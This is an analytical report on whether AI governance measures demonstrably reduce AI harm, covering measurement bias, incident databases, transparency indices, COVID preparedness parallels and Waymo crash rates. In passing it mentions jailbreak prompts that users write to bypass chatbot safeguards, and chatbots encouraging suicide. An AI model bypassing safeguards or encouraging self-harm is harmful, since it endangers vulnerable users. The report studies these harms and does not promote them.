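The ban had made little visible difference to other services on its first day. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible, according to *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, UA.News' summary of a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. Nudification sites may also cause more harm than Grok now does. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation,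 mapped 181 of them, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the news site 444.

The opposite mistake is also possible. X may have acted in January partly because governments were investigating it and it expected stricter rules. If so, governance reduced harm before the ban existed, and a study that measures effects only from December would miss this.

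### Does news coverage come before regulation?

If incidents prompt laws by attracting news coverage, coverage should rise before regulation does. An informal online analysis tested this for 2015 to 2025 using news articles from GDELT (a worldwide news database), Google search data, and a hand-coded list of regulatory events.

AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. News coverage and Google searches also rose. The amount of coverage did not help to predict regulation once search interest was controlled for. Search interest predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905), so if anything, journalists seem to have followed the public.

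Regulation grew fastest when coverage of AI was most positive, which counts against the idea that alarming stories drive AI laws. Governments may instead act because a technology has become prominent, or because they want to keep up with other countries.

The evidence is weak, however. The author could not determine whether public attention leads to regulation or whether laws, coverage and new AI products rise together. Judging by the monthly rates, there were only about 14 regulatory events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after it. Most of the change happened around a single product launch, which makes the possible causes hard to separate. The analysis also measured the amount and tone of coverage, not the number of incidents, so it cannot show whether incidents prompt laws.

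The dates of laws are a poor guide to when governments decided to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's launch, but legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models because of ChatGPT. Italy was able to restrict ChatGPT within about 120 days of its launch by using existing data protection law. Regulation can appear to come before or after the same wave of media coverage, depending on which date a researcher chooses.

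### Errors in an index used as a cause

Many studies would treat a governance index as the cause and incidents as the effect, and estimate how many fewer incidents go with each extra point on the index. Random error in the index makes this estimate too small. With a single index and no other variables, the formula is:

estimated effect = true effect × reliability of the index

Suppose each extra point of true governance prevents 2 incidents a year, and the index has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in scores is real and half is error. A study using the index will estimate that each point prevents only 1 incident a year. Countries that score 20 points above average are, on average, only 10 points better governed, and the other 10 points are measurement error. The 10 real points prevent 20 incidents a year, but the study divides those 20 incidents by 20 points.

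Adding more countries makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Random error in the incident counts is less harmful because it makes the estimate less certain without shrinking it on average.

Controlling for wealth can make the shrinkage worse. In Levy Yeyati's data, income and region explain 39% of the variation in the Oxford Insights scores. If that index had a reliability of 0.5, 50 of every 100 units of variation would be real and 50 would be error. The controls would remove 39 of the real units and none of the error, leaving 11 real units out of 61. The estimate would shrink to 18% of the true effect, so a true effect of 2 incidents per point would look like 0.36. With a reliability of 0.8, it would shrink to 67%. Nobody has published the index's reliability, so a weak correlation between its scores and incident counts would be little evidence that governance has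 no effect.

Measurement error that depends on governance can change the sign of an estimate, whereas random error, on average, only shrinks it towards zero. The table shows three invented countries in which better governance reduces harm but also increases reporting.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance score | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
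| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **50** | **90** | **120** |

Each extra point of governance is associated with 5 fewer harms but 1.75 more recorded incidents. An analyst who had only the recorded figures would wrongly conclude that governance causes incidents, and more data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

Errors in the index can also depend on incidents. Reviewers who read about a company's security breach may mark down its policies on unrelated matters. Companies with more incidents would then get lower grades even if their policies had no effect on safety, which would make good policies look more protective than they are.

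### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index is a useful parallel because researchers have tested it against a real disaster. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, helps to produce it. The first edition came out in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The index was meant to help countries find and fix weaknesses, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

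Early studies found more deaths in countries rated as better prepared. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that COVID-19 deaths per million people had a correlation of 0.31 with the Global Health Security index and 0.37 with the World Health Organization's (WHO) preparedness scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, so agreement between indices did not mean that either could predict deaths.

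The result also depended on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between the index and deaths per head was 0.52 early in the pandemic. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have fewer deaths per head.

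One reason for the early results is that well-prepared countries count their deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported deaths with estimates of all COVID-19 deaths. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. At those rates, a country with 10,000 deaths would report 7,500, while one with 20,000 would report 1,800. Among countries with similar incomes, a 10% higher score on the index was associated with a 10.6% higher share of deaths reported.

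Age also matters, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have older populations. The table shows how the result changed as the researchers corrected for each problem. A figure of 1.09 means that, of two countries with the same income per head, the one with a 10% higher index score had a 9% higher death rate.

| Measure of deaths | After 100 days | After 300 days |
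|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The corrections reversed the direction of the result, but most of these figures could be due to chance. Only the 0.84 estimate has a 95% confidence interval (0.75 to 0.95) clearly below 1.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers reached a similar conclusion for 183 countries (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*). To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by the number it would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. This adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess death rates from 0.11 to −0.39.

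The 2023 paper's result depended on which estimates of excess deaths it used. Countries without good death records need a statistical model to estimate these deaths, and the paper used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The association disappeared when the researchers switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries with low preparedness scores, the Institute's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. The researchers suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* relied too much on reported deaths, which would carry the under-reporting into their estimates, but nobody knows which estimates are right.

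Some of the paper's researchers worked for NTI, which had an interest in showing that its index works. NTI announced the findings under the headline *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*. "Strongly" overstates the result, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries, and the headline does not mention the failed checks.

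AI researchers would find it harder than epidemiologists to correct for underreporting. Epidemiologists can estimate how many COVID-19 deaths went unreported because many countries count all deaths, whatever the cause. No country counts all scams, wrongful refusals or psychological harms, so researchers can't estimate AI's share in the same way.

Correcting for under-reporting also does not remove confounders. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries that scored higher on a preparedness index had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the index mainly reflects a country's general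 capacity, of which preparedness is one part.

Preparedness may still have an effect. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, and most of the countries were relatively rich. In the 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues, preparedness was associated with fewer deaths in all four income groups, but the association was not statistically significant in any of them.

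General capacity seems to matter more than preparedness itself. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the index's score for a country's political, social and economic conditions correlated at −0.59 with the adjusted death figures, compared with −0.25 for its score for detecting outbreaks. It was also the only part of the index still associated with fewer deaths on all three sets of estimates. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between income per head and age-adjusted excess mortality in a selection of countries. A study relating AI governance scores to harm could easily have the same problem, since the scores may also reflect how well a country is run.

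## Which published causal claims from these data hold up?

The claim that the Foundation Model Transparency Index led companies to disclose more is the only one of the six in the table with good support. Each of the others rests on a correlation, a single company or a comparison with a projected trend, and the data cannot rule out other explanations.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that find their own incidents comply far more with EU rules | 480 incidents, 24 of them found internally | Partly true by definition |
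| An update to ChatGPT reduced incidents | Counts of jailbreak prompts before and after June 2023 | Plausible for jailbreaks, untested for incidents |
| Signing the EU's code made companies more transparent | 13 companies' transparency scores | Very unlikely, because of the timing |
| Strong EU regulation fails to make companies safer | One company's safety grade | Unsupported |
| Transparency makes countries' AI institutions more mature | Country scores from one edition of an index | Untested |
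| The transparency index led companies to disclose more | New facts in reports that the index had requested | Well supported |

### Companies that find their own incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, took 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, after removing scams, misinformation and other cases that did not suit their question. They used software to search the reports for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions from the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and from a voluntary framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

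Organisations found the problem through their own monitoring in 24 of the incidents, and outsiders such as journalists, users or regulators found it in the other 456. The software rated 21 of the 24 (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's rule that providers must monitor high-risk systems after release, compared with only about 24 of the 456 (5.3%). The researchers round the ratio of 16.5 to 17 and describe internal monitoring as a likely "major compliance catalyst".

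The software judged compliance with the monitoring rule from words about monitoring in the reports and from how the incident was detected. The method of detection is also what separates the two groups. A rule that gave credit for internal detection alone would show 100% compliance in one group and 0% in the other, whatever else the organisations did. The actual rule is less extreme, since three of the 24 failed it. But the paper does not explain how the two inputs combine, so readers cannot tell how much of the 17-fold gap comes from the definition.

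The search for words has a similar bias. A company that announces its own incident usually explains how it found the problem, so its statement will mention monitoring. A journalist who reports a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe how the software's maker monitors its product, even if that monitoring is good.

The gap is much smaller on the NIST framework, where 95.8% of internally found incidents and 58.1% of the others showed high or moderate alignment, a ratio of 1.65. Scores on that framework also reflect steps such as withdrawing a faulty system, which depend less directly on who found the fault. They still partly reflect monitoring and disclosure, so even 1.65 may be too high.

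The main problem with this comparison is that it is partly true by definition, which the published significance test (p < 0.001) cannot detect. The test does make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. With only 24 cases, the true share in the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%, but even 69% is far above 5.3%.

Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general. They also warn that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly, so the 24 may be unusually well-governed cases. They tell readers not to interpret the gap as a causal effect, but they also use it to suggest that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organisations monitored their systems.

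"Compliance" is also a loose term here. The sample starts in 2020, but the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so many of these organisations had no such law to comply with. The ratings measure whether public reports describe something resembling what the Act now requires.

The paper's policy advice makes another causal claim, that binding rules with penalties seem to work better than voluntary ones, but its own figures don't support this. The software found high alignment with the voluntary NIST framework in 48.8% of incidents, but conclusive compliance with the data protection law in only 3.7% of the incidents to which that law applied. These figures appear to favor voluntary rules, but they can't show which kind works better because the software looked for different words under each framework.

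The study supports the descriptive claim that fewer than one in ten of these incidents had public reports with evidence of continuous monitoring, but it did not measure whether monitoring reduces harm.

### The ChatGPT update of June 2023

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) mainly study how regulators might cope with a growing flow of reports about AI. They make a forecast and a causal claim, which need to be assessed separately.

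In the worst of the forecast's three scenarios, which the researchers derived from a smoothed version of the OECD monitor's data, incidents could reach 2,500 a month by 2030. That isn't absurd as a forecast of the monitor's count, which averaged 326 a month in the half-year to January 2026. The count would have to grow by about 50% a year, roughly as fast as the AI Incident Database has been growing. But the paper first appeared in January 2025, so most of the data available for the forecast came from before the series break of November 2024.

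The causal claim is that a company's action, in this case OpenAI's June 2023 update of ChatGPT, can reduce the number of jailbreak prompts, which are messages users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. These prompts are not incidents, and the only comparison is between their number after the update and a projection of the earlier trend.

A projection is a weak substitute for a real comparison, especially for a product that was seven months old. Suppose users had shared 100, 200, 300 and 400 new jailbreak prompts in the four months before an update, and 250 in the month after it. Extending the straight line gives 500, so the update seems to have prevented 250 prompts. If growth had been about to level off at 400, the update prevented 150. If the novelty was wearing off and the number would have dropped to 250 anyway, it prevented none.

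There are good reasons to think the trend would have changed even without the update. Many students were about to go on holiday, and people who shared jailbreaks publicly had learned that companies read them too, which gave them a reason to move to private groups. Counts of jailbreak prompts for other chatbots over the same months would have helped separate the update's effect from these other causes.

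The update may well have stopped some known jailbreaks from working, but that does not mean it reduced incidents. Most jailbreak prompts probably harm nobody, and many of the worst recorded harms, such as chatbots encouraging suicide, did not require the user to deliberately bypass a safeguard.

### Companies that signed the EU's code

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Wan and colleagues found that the eight signatories in their 2025 transparency index scored 11.2 points higher on average than the five companies that had not signed. This difference alone does not show that signing made companies more open.

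The EU's code is very unlikely to have influenced the index scores, given the dates. Companies wrote their reports for the index in May and June 2025, and the EU published the code while the scoring was under way. The relevant duties took effect in August 2025, and fines were not possible until a year later. Wan and colleagues also believe the code did not influence the scores. Companies could still add information in August and September, so a small effect is possible.

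Much of the gap in scores between signatories and the other companies comes from which companies wrote their own reports. Those reports scored about twice as high as the ones the researchers compiled, and five of the eight signatories wrote their own, compared with two of the five others. The table separates the two kinds of report. More open companies may also have been more willing to sign.

| Average score | Signatories | Non-signatories | Gap |
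|---|---|---|---|
| Company wrote the report | 56.4 (5 companies) | 48.5 (2 companies) | 7.9 |
| Researchers compiled the report | 26.0 (3 companies) | 24.0 (3 companies) | 2.0 |
| **All companies** | **45.0 (8 companies)** | **33.8 (5 companies)** | **11.2** |

The gap is smaller within each kind of report than it is overall, and with so few companies it could easily be due to chance. Randomly dividing the 13 companies into groups of eight and five would produce a difference of 11.2 points or more about 45% of the time.

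The gap also depends on individual companies. Excluding IBM, which scored 95, shrinks it to 4.1 points. Counting xAI as a non-signatory, because it signed only part of the code, widens it to 18.9 points.

Wan and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the code affected what companies write. Google's latest safety framework added the risk of harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk. This match is more persuasive than the averages, although Google may already have been working on manipulation. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped to write the code and so has an interest in its success, but the paper plays down the code's effect on the scores.

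A later edition might show an effect of the law itself. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they sign the code, and the researchers aligned their indicators with the EU's template for that summary. If training data scores rose at companies that had never disclosed anything about it, the legal duty would be the obvious explanation.

### Mistral's last place

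The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists "European dissonance" among its main findings. The Institute notes that the EU leads in AI safety regulation, yet the top European AI company, Mistral, came last in the index. The Institute does not claim that regulation has failed, but the contrast is only notable if readers expect strict laws to make local companies safer.

The comparison does not separate regulated companies from unregulated ones. The AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Anthropic and OpenAI, which came first and second, must follow the same rules there as Mistral.

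The dates are a problem here too. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models. This was also the first edition to include Mistral, so there is no grade from before the law to compare with Mistral's current one.

The largest weakness is that the claim rests on one company, Mistral. The five American companies scored between 0.65 and 2.66, a range of two full grades, despite being based in the same country. If xAI had been the only American company in the index, the same reasoning would have produced an "American dissonance". In another finding, the Institute concludes that poor safety is "a global problem, not a regional one" because it gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

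Mistral's own choices explain its place more directly. It has published no safety framework, did not complete the Future of Life Institute's survey and does badly on safety benchmarks. According to the institute, its leaders also play down the risks of the most advanced AI. Mistral scored 18 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index, the lowest of the companies that had signed the whole code. Both scorecards rely heavily on what a company publishes, so they are good evidence that Mistral discloses little but weaker evidence about how safely it works, and they are not evidence about the AI Act.

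### Transparent countries and mature institutions

*Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, a World Economic Forum article about the AGILE Index, reports that countries with publicly available data on AI governance, such as their regulatory frameworks, score markedly higher on indicators of institutional maturity. It concludes that "Transparency itself becomes a driver of progress", reasoning that countries can compare themselves and learn from one another.

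The article gives no figure for the difference and no comparison over time. The two things it compares, publishing and scoring well, also overlap. A country with no AI law has no law to publish and gets no points for one. A country that keeps its framework internal may look the same to researchers who work from public documents. The two would therefore go together even if no government had learned anything from another.

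Wealth is an obvious confounder. The article reports a gap of more than 40 percentage points between high-income and middle-income countries in the capacity to implement regulation, and rich countries also have more staff to publish documents. Causation could also run the other way, since a government with a working regulator has more to report.

Governments copy one another's policies, so the proposed mechanism is reasonable. To support it, someone would have to show that countries that began publishing more went on to improve faster than similar countries that did not.

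The link between AI readiness and good government in Zakharkina (2025), *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, disappears when each country is compared only with itself over time. She matched the Oxford Insights readiness scores of 97 countries with the Chandler Good Government Index, which rates governments in general, for each year from 2021 to 2024. In a model that uses differences between countries, 10 extra points of readiness went with a government rating 0.039 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. When she compared each country only with itself in other years, 10 extra points went with a rating about 0.008 lower, a result that could easily have been due to chance.

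The most likely reason is that well-run countries were already good at both. About 90% of the variation that readiness left unexplained came from lasting differences between countries. Four years is a short time for institutions to improve, though, and random errors in the yearly scores hide small real changes. Zakharkina has therefore not ruled out that readiness helps, but she has shown that the strong correlation between countries is no evidence that it does.

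### Studies of rules and incidents across countries

Very few studies compare governance and incident counts across countries, and none appears to test whether adopting a particular AI law changed the number of incidents. The two that come closest found similar patterns but interpreted them in opposite ways.

In *AI literacy for safe deployment*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) combined the OECD monitor's incident counts for 62 countries from 2014 to 2024 with scores from the Tortoise index. Countries with more AI talent had more reported incidents, which Park, Kim and Kim attribute partly to greater AI use and better reporting. The link was weaker in countries with a more mature "operating environment", Tortoise's measure of institutional and regulatory conditions. The researchers conclude that good governance reduces the risk that comes with more AI talent.

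*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) studied ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. It measured governance by the United Nations' score for online public services, and the outcome was whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident in a country that year. Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their online services improved. Niu suggests that highly digital administrations deal with failures internally, so fewer of them become public.

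Niu's examples are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically sent false debt notices to welfare recipients. Both governments scored very well on digital services, and in both cases harm built up for a long time before it drew much public attention. Niu also acknowledges that the public record would look the same if well-run states had fewer failures. Park and colleagues' lower counts could likewise come from less harm or from less reporting of it. Their data also span the OECD's change of method in November 2024. Tortoise first published its index in 2019, so the early years of the panel need some substitute for its scores.

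Niu's study is also very small. The main estimate uses 80 observations and implies that a rise of 0.1 in the online services score (0 to 1) lowers the chance of a recorded incident by about 10 percentage points. With only ten countries, the plausible range runs from 21 points lower to 1 point higher. A second version of the test had to drop every country that had an incident in all years or in none, which left six countries.

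A supplementary table uses the Oxford Insights readiness scores to compare liberal market economies, such as the United States, with coordinated ones, such as Germany, where employers, unions and banks cooperate more closely. The coordinated economies score 4.9 points higher, but the plausible range is from 3 points lower to 13 points higher. The table has only 60 observations, from six years of scores for ten countries. Because a country's type of economy hardly ever changes, these are closer to ten observations than to 60. Niu calls the whole analysis a "plausibility probe", which is fair.

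### The index that made companies disclose

The sixth claim is that the Foundation Model Transparency Index caused companies to disclose more. The reports that the researchers requested for the 2024 edition contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, and every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published something new.

This claim is better supported than the others because the steps between cause and effect are visible. The researchers sent the company a question, and its written answer contained a fact that had not been public. Nobody has seen a company decide to disclose something because it had signed the EU's code.

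The rival explanation, that the companies would have published these facts anyway, could account for most of the effect only if 14 companies had decided within the same few months to release facts that happened to match the same list of questions. A few probably would have released some of them later, for instance in a technical report on their next model.

The content of the answers also fits. Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create their training data, which companies rarely announce unless asked. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, or explained how they enforced their usage policies. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from new information.

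The 2025 edition offers a second test, over a much shorter period. The researchers sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. Companies then clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The companies, models and questions stayed the same, so they cannot explain the rise. However, some changes corrected the researchers' mistakes or clarified existing disclosures, so the rise overstates how much new information companies disclosed.

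The 16.6 figure could be too high, because the researchers' 2023 search may have missed some public facts and they have an interest in showing that their index works. But they published the companies' reports, so anyone can check whether an answer in them was available earlier.

A request affects only the companies that agree to take part, and half as many agreed in 2025 as in 2024. The companies that refuse may have the most to hide.

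The effect may also not last. AI21 Labs wrote a report in both years, but the second left out the computing and energy figures that were in the first. No one has tested whether companies that disclosed more went on to cause less harm.

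## What research designs could show that a rule or practice reduces AI harm?

Researchers could show that a rule reduces AI harm by comparing places or companies with and without it, provided that the rule does not also make the records of harm more complete. Economists have used such comparisons for decades. Suitable records are scarce, because most AI harms have no official register and no data on how much the systems involved are used. Self-driving cars come closest to having both.

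### Three designs

Each design estimates what would have happened without the rule. The examples use invented crash rates per million miles.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a rule with the change in a place that did not. Suppose the crash rate falls from 4.0 to 3.0 in a state with a new rule and from 5.0 to 4.5 in a neighbouring state without one. The rates fell by 1.0 and 0.5, so the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 0.5. The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the rule the first state's rate would have changed by as much as its neighbour's. Researchers can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though not proven.

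An interrupted time series needs data only from the place that adopted the rule, but it needs many measurements before and after. Researchers fit a trend to the earlier figures, extend it past the date of the rule, and check whether the later figures jump away from it or follow a different slope. They assume that the old trend would have continued without the rule and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at about the same time. The claim about ChatGPT's June 2023 update rested on a simple version of this design, and it came into doubt because the school holidays started at about the same time.

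Synthetic control suits cases in which one place adopts a rule and no other place closely resembles it. Researchers mix several places without the rule, choosing weights so that the mix matches the first place in the years before the rule. For example, if the state with the rule had 3.0 crashes before adopting it, a mix of 60% of a state with 2.0 and 40% of a state with 4.5 matches it. If those two states later have 2.2 and 4.0, the mix is at 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 2.92. If the state with the rule is then at 2.4, the estimated reduction is about 0.5. The method assumes that the mix would have kept matching the state if the state had not adopted the rule. As a check, researchers repeat the analysis for each of the other states as if it had adopted the rule. If many of these tests produce gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence that the rule reduced crashes.

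All three designs also assume that the rule does not affect the comparison group. This is often doubtful for AI, because a developer that adds a safeguard to comply with one state's rule will usually release the same model everywhere. People in the comparison states then benefit too, so a study could find no effect even if the rule reduced harm.

### What goes wrong with news-based counts

When incidents are counted from news reports, the assumptions must hold for reporting as well as for harm. A rule that also raises reporting, like the reporting law in the earlier example, violates them. In difference-in-differences, the counts in the two places no longer have parallel trends. In an interrupted time series, the extra reporting appears as a jump on the date of the rule. In a synthetic control, the mix of comparison places no longer matches the place with the rule.

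A study of whether a rule reduces harm should use an outcome that people record the same way with or without the rule, and a known denominator, such as miles driven or the number of people surveyed. For AI scams, researchers could ask random samples of people in two countries the same questions before and after one of them passes a law. Hospital admissions for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers would not depend on news coverage, but a chatbot rule might barely change them. If chatbots contributed to 2% of admissions and a rule halved that contribution, total admissions would fall by only 1%, which few studies could detect.

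### Self-driving cars: crashes per mile

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report a crash if the vehicle was driving itself, or assisting a driver, within 30 seconds of the impact. The requirement was meant to find defects. Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles travel, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the figures are not adjusted for mileage.

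Raw crash counts can be misleading because they don't account for miles driven, crash severity or unreported crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). It drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026, and many of the crashes that companies report are very minor. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those with injuries.

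Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this difference by reading the crash descriptions. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. They started with 1,692 records for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed events that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automated system, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%), of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

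Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table shows crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024: crashes a person would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024: crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026: crashes with injuries | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
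| Waymo, to June 2026: an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two sources nearly agree on how much lower Waymo's injury crash rate is than human drivers', although the rates themselves differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone claims an injury, while the IIHS researchers counted only those that a person would have reported. For human drivers, Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Each method counts Waymo and human crashes in roughly the same way, so much of the bias cancels out.

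The choices matter more for single cities. In San Francisco the IIHS researchers found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The estimated reduction is 76% with the IIHS figures and 90% with Waymo's. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes also raises its overall human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 74% to 82%.

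Airbag deployments are the better outcome measure because an airbag goes off whether or not anyone reports the crash to the police or complains of pain. They also depend less on how many people are in the car, and almost half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, which left fewer people at risk of injury. Waymo finds an 82% reduction on this measure even without adjusting for unreported crashes.

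Some critics cited by Infobae object that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, since the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo points to a study it took part in, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles and compared its cars with all vehicles and with newer ones (model years 2018 to 2021). Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all vehicles and 90% fewer than the newer ones, so newer technology seems to explain little of the gap. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower rate than the average human's does not by itself make a car "safe".

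Nobody can calculate the same crash rate for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers judged that 50 crashes of Cruise's cars would have been worth reporting, but that count can't be converted to a rate without mileage. A company with a poor record has the most reason to keep its mileage private, so Waymo's rate is not a fair guide to the whole industry.

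These studies compare a technology with human drivers and do not test a rule. But the same data could be used to test one, such as a state's new licensing requirement for robotaxis. Researchers would compare airbag crashes per million miles in that state and in others, before and after the requirement took effect. The difficulty is that these crashes are rare. Even a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 220 crashes beforehand to have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that cut them by a quarter. At 0.29 crashes per million miles, this means about 760 million miles before the rule and as many after it. Waymo would need almost four years at its recent pace to drive that far in each period.

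### The 2025 amendment to the crash reports

NHTSA changed its reporting order on 16 June 2025, so raw counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Under the old version, a company had to report any physical contact that caused or might have caused damage, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes, except where the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself.

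The amendment also calls for one report per crash, where several companies used to report the same one, and ends scheduled updates that added nothing new. Before 2025, 1,692 records described 977 incidents. At that rate, removing every duplicate would cut the number of records by 42% even if the number of incidents stayed the same. For driver-assistance systems that need an attentive human, such as Tesla's Autopilot, a crash that only leads to a tow no longer has to be reported. NHTSA keeps the data from before and after the change in separate files, and anyone who joins them and plots the total will see a fall partly caused by the new rules.

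Severe outcomes for fully automated cars should be comparable before and after the break, because companies must still report every crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit.

Reporting of minor injuries is less certain. Waymo says that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the order doesn't seem to require a report if, for example, another car bumps a stopped robotaxi, the damage is below $1,000, and the other driver complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, but its injury figures could be slightly too low from June 2025.

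Researchers could check this by testing whether injury crashes fell relative to airbag crashes after that date. Waymo's last two data releases imply about 27 injury crashes and 14 airbag crashes between April and June 2026, a ratio of 1.9, compared with 2.4 over all earlier miles. The ratio would fall like this if minor injuries were missing from the data. However, the numbers are small enough for the difference to be chance, and the earlier miles include nine months under the new rules. Waymo publishes a list of the reports it counts for each outcome, so researchers could easily run a proper test at the date of the change.

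### A precedent: data-breach notification laws

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Other states followed at different times, and by 2018 all 50 had such a law. Like a duty to report AI incidents, these laws force companies to disclose failures, and supporters expected the embarrassment to push companies to improve their security.

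*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted a disclosure law with states that had none at the time. It used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an estimated 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only through 2006, found no statistically significant effect, so ending the study then would have missed the reduction.

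The study was possible because the researchers used reports of identity theft, which came from victims and could be related to each state's population. A count of announced breaches would have risen in every state that passed a law, because the law produced the announcements.

Even this outcome was not fully independent of the laws. A person who receives a warning letter may check their bank account, find a theft they would have missed, and report it. That would raise the number of reports in states with a law and hide part of the benefit. National companies also sometimes notified customers in every state, which would shrink the difference between states.

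The standard regression for studying laws that take effect at different times partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, which can distort the estimate if a law's effect grows over the years. Newer methods compare each state only with states that have not yet adopted the law.

### Estimating missed incidents from two databases

If researchers must use news-based counts, they can at least estimate how many incidents the databases missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch carries the mark.

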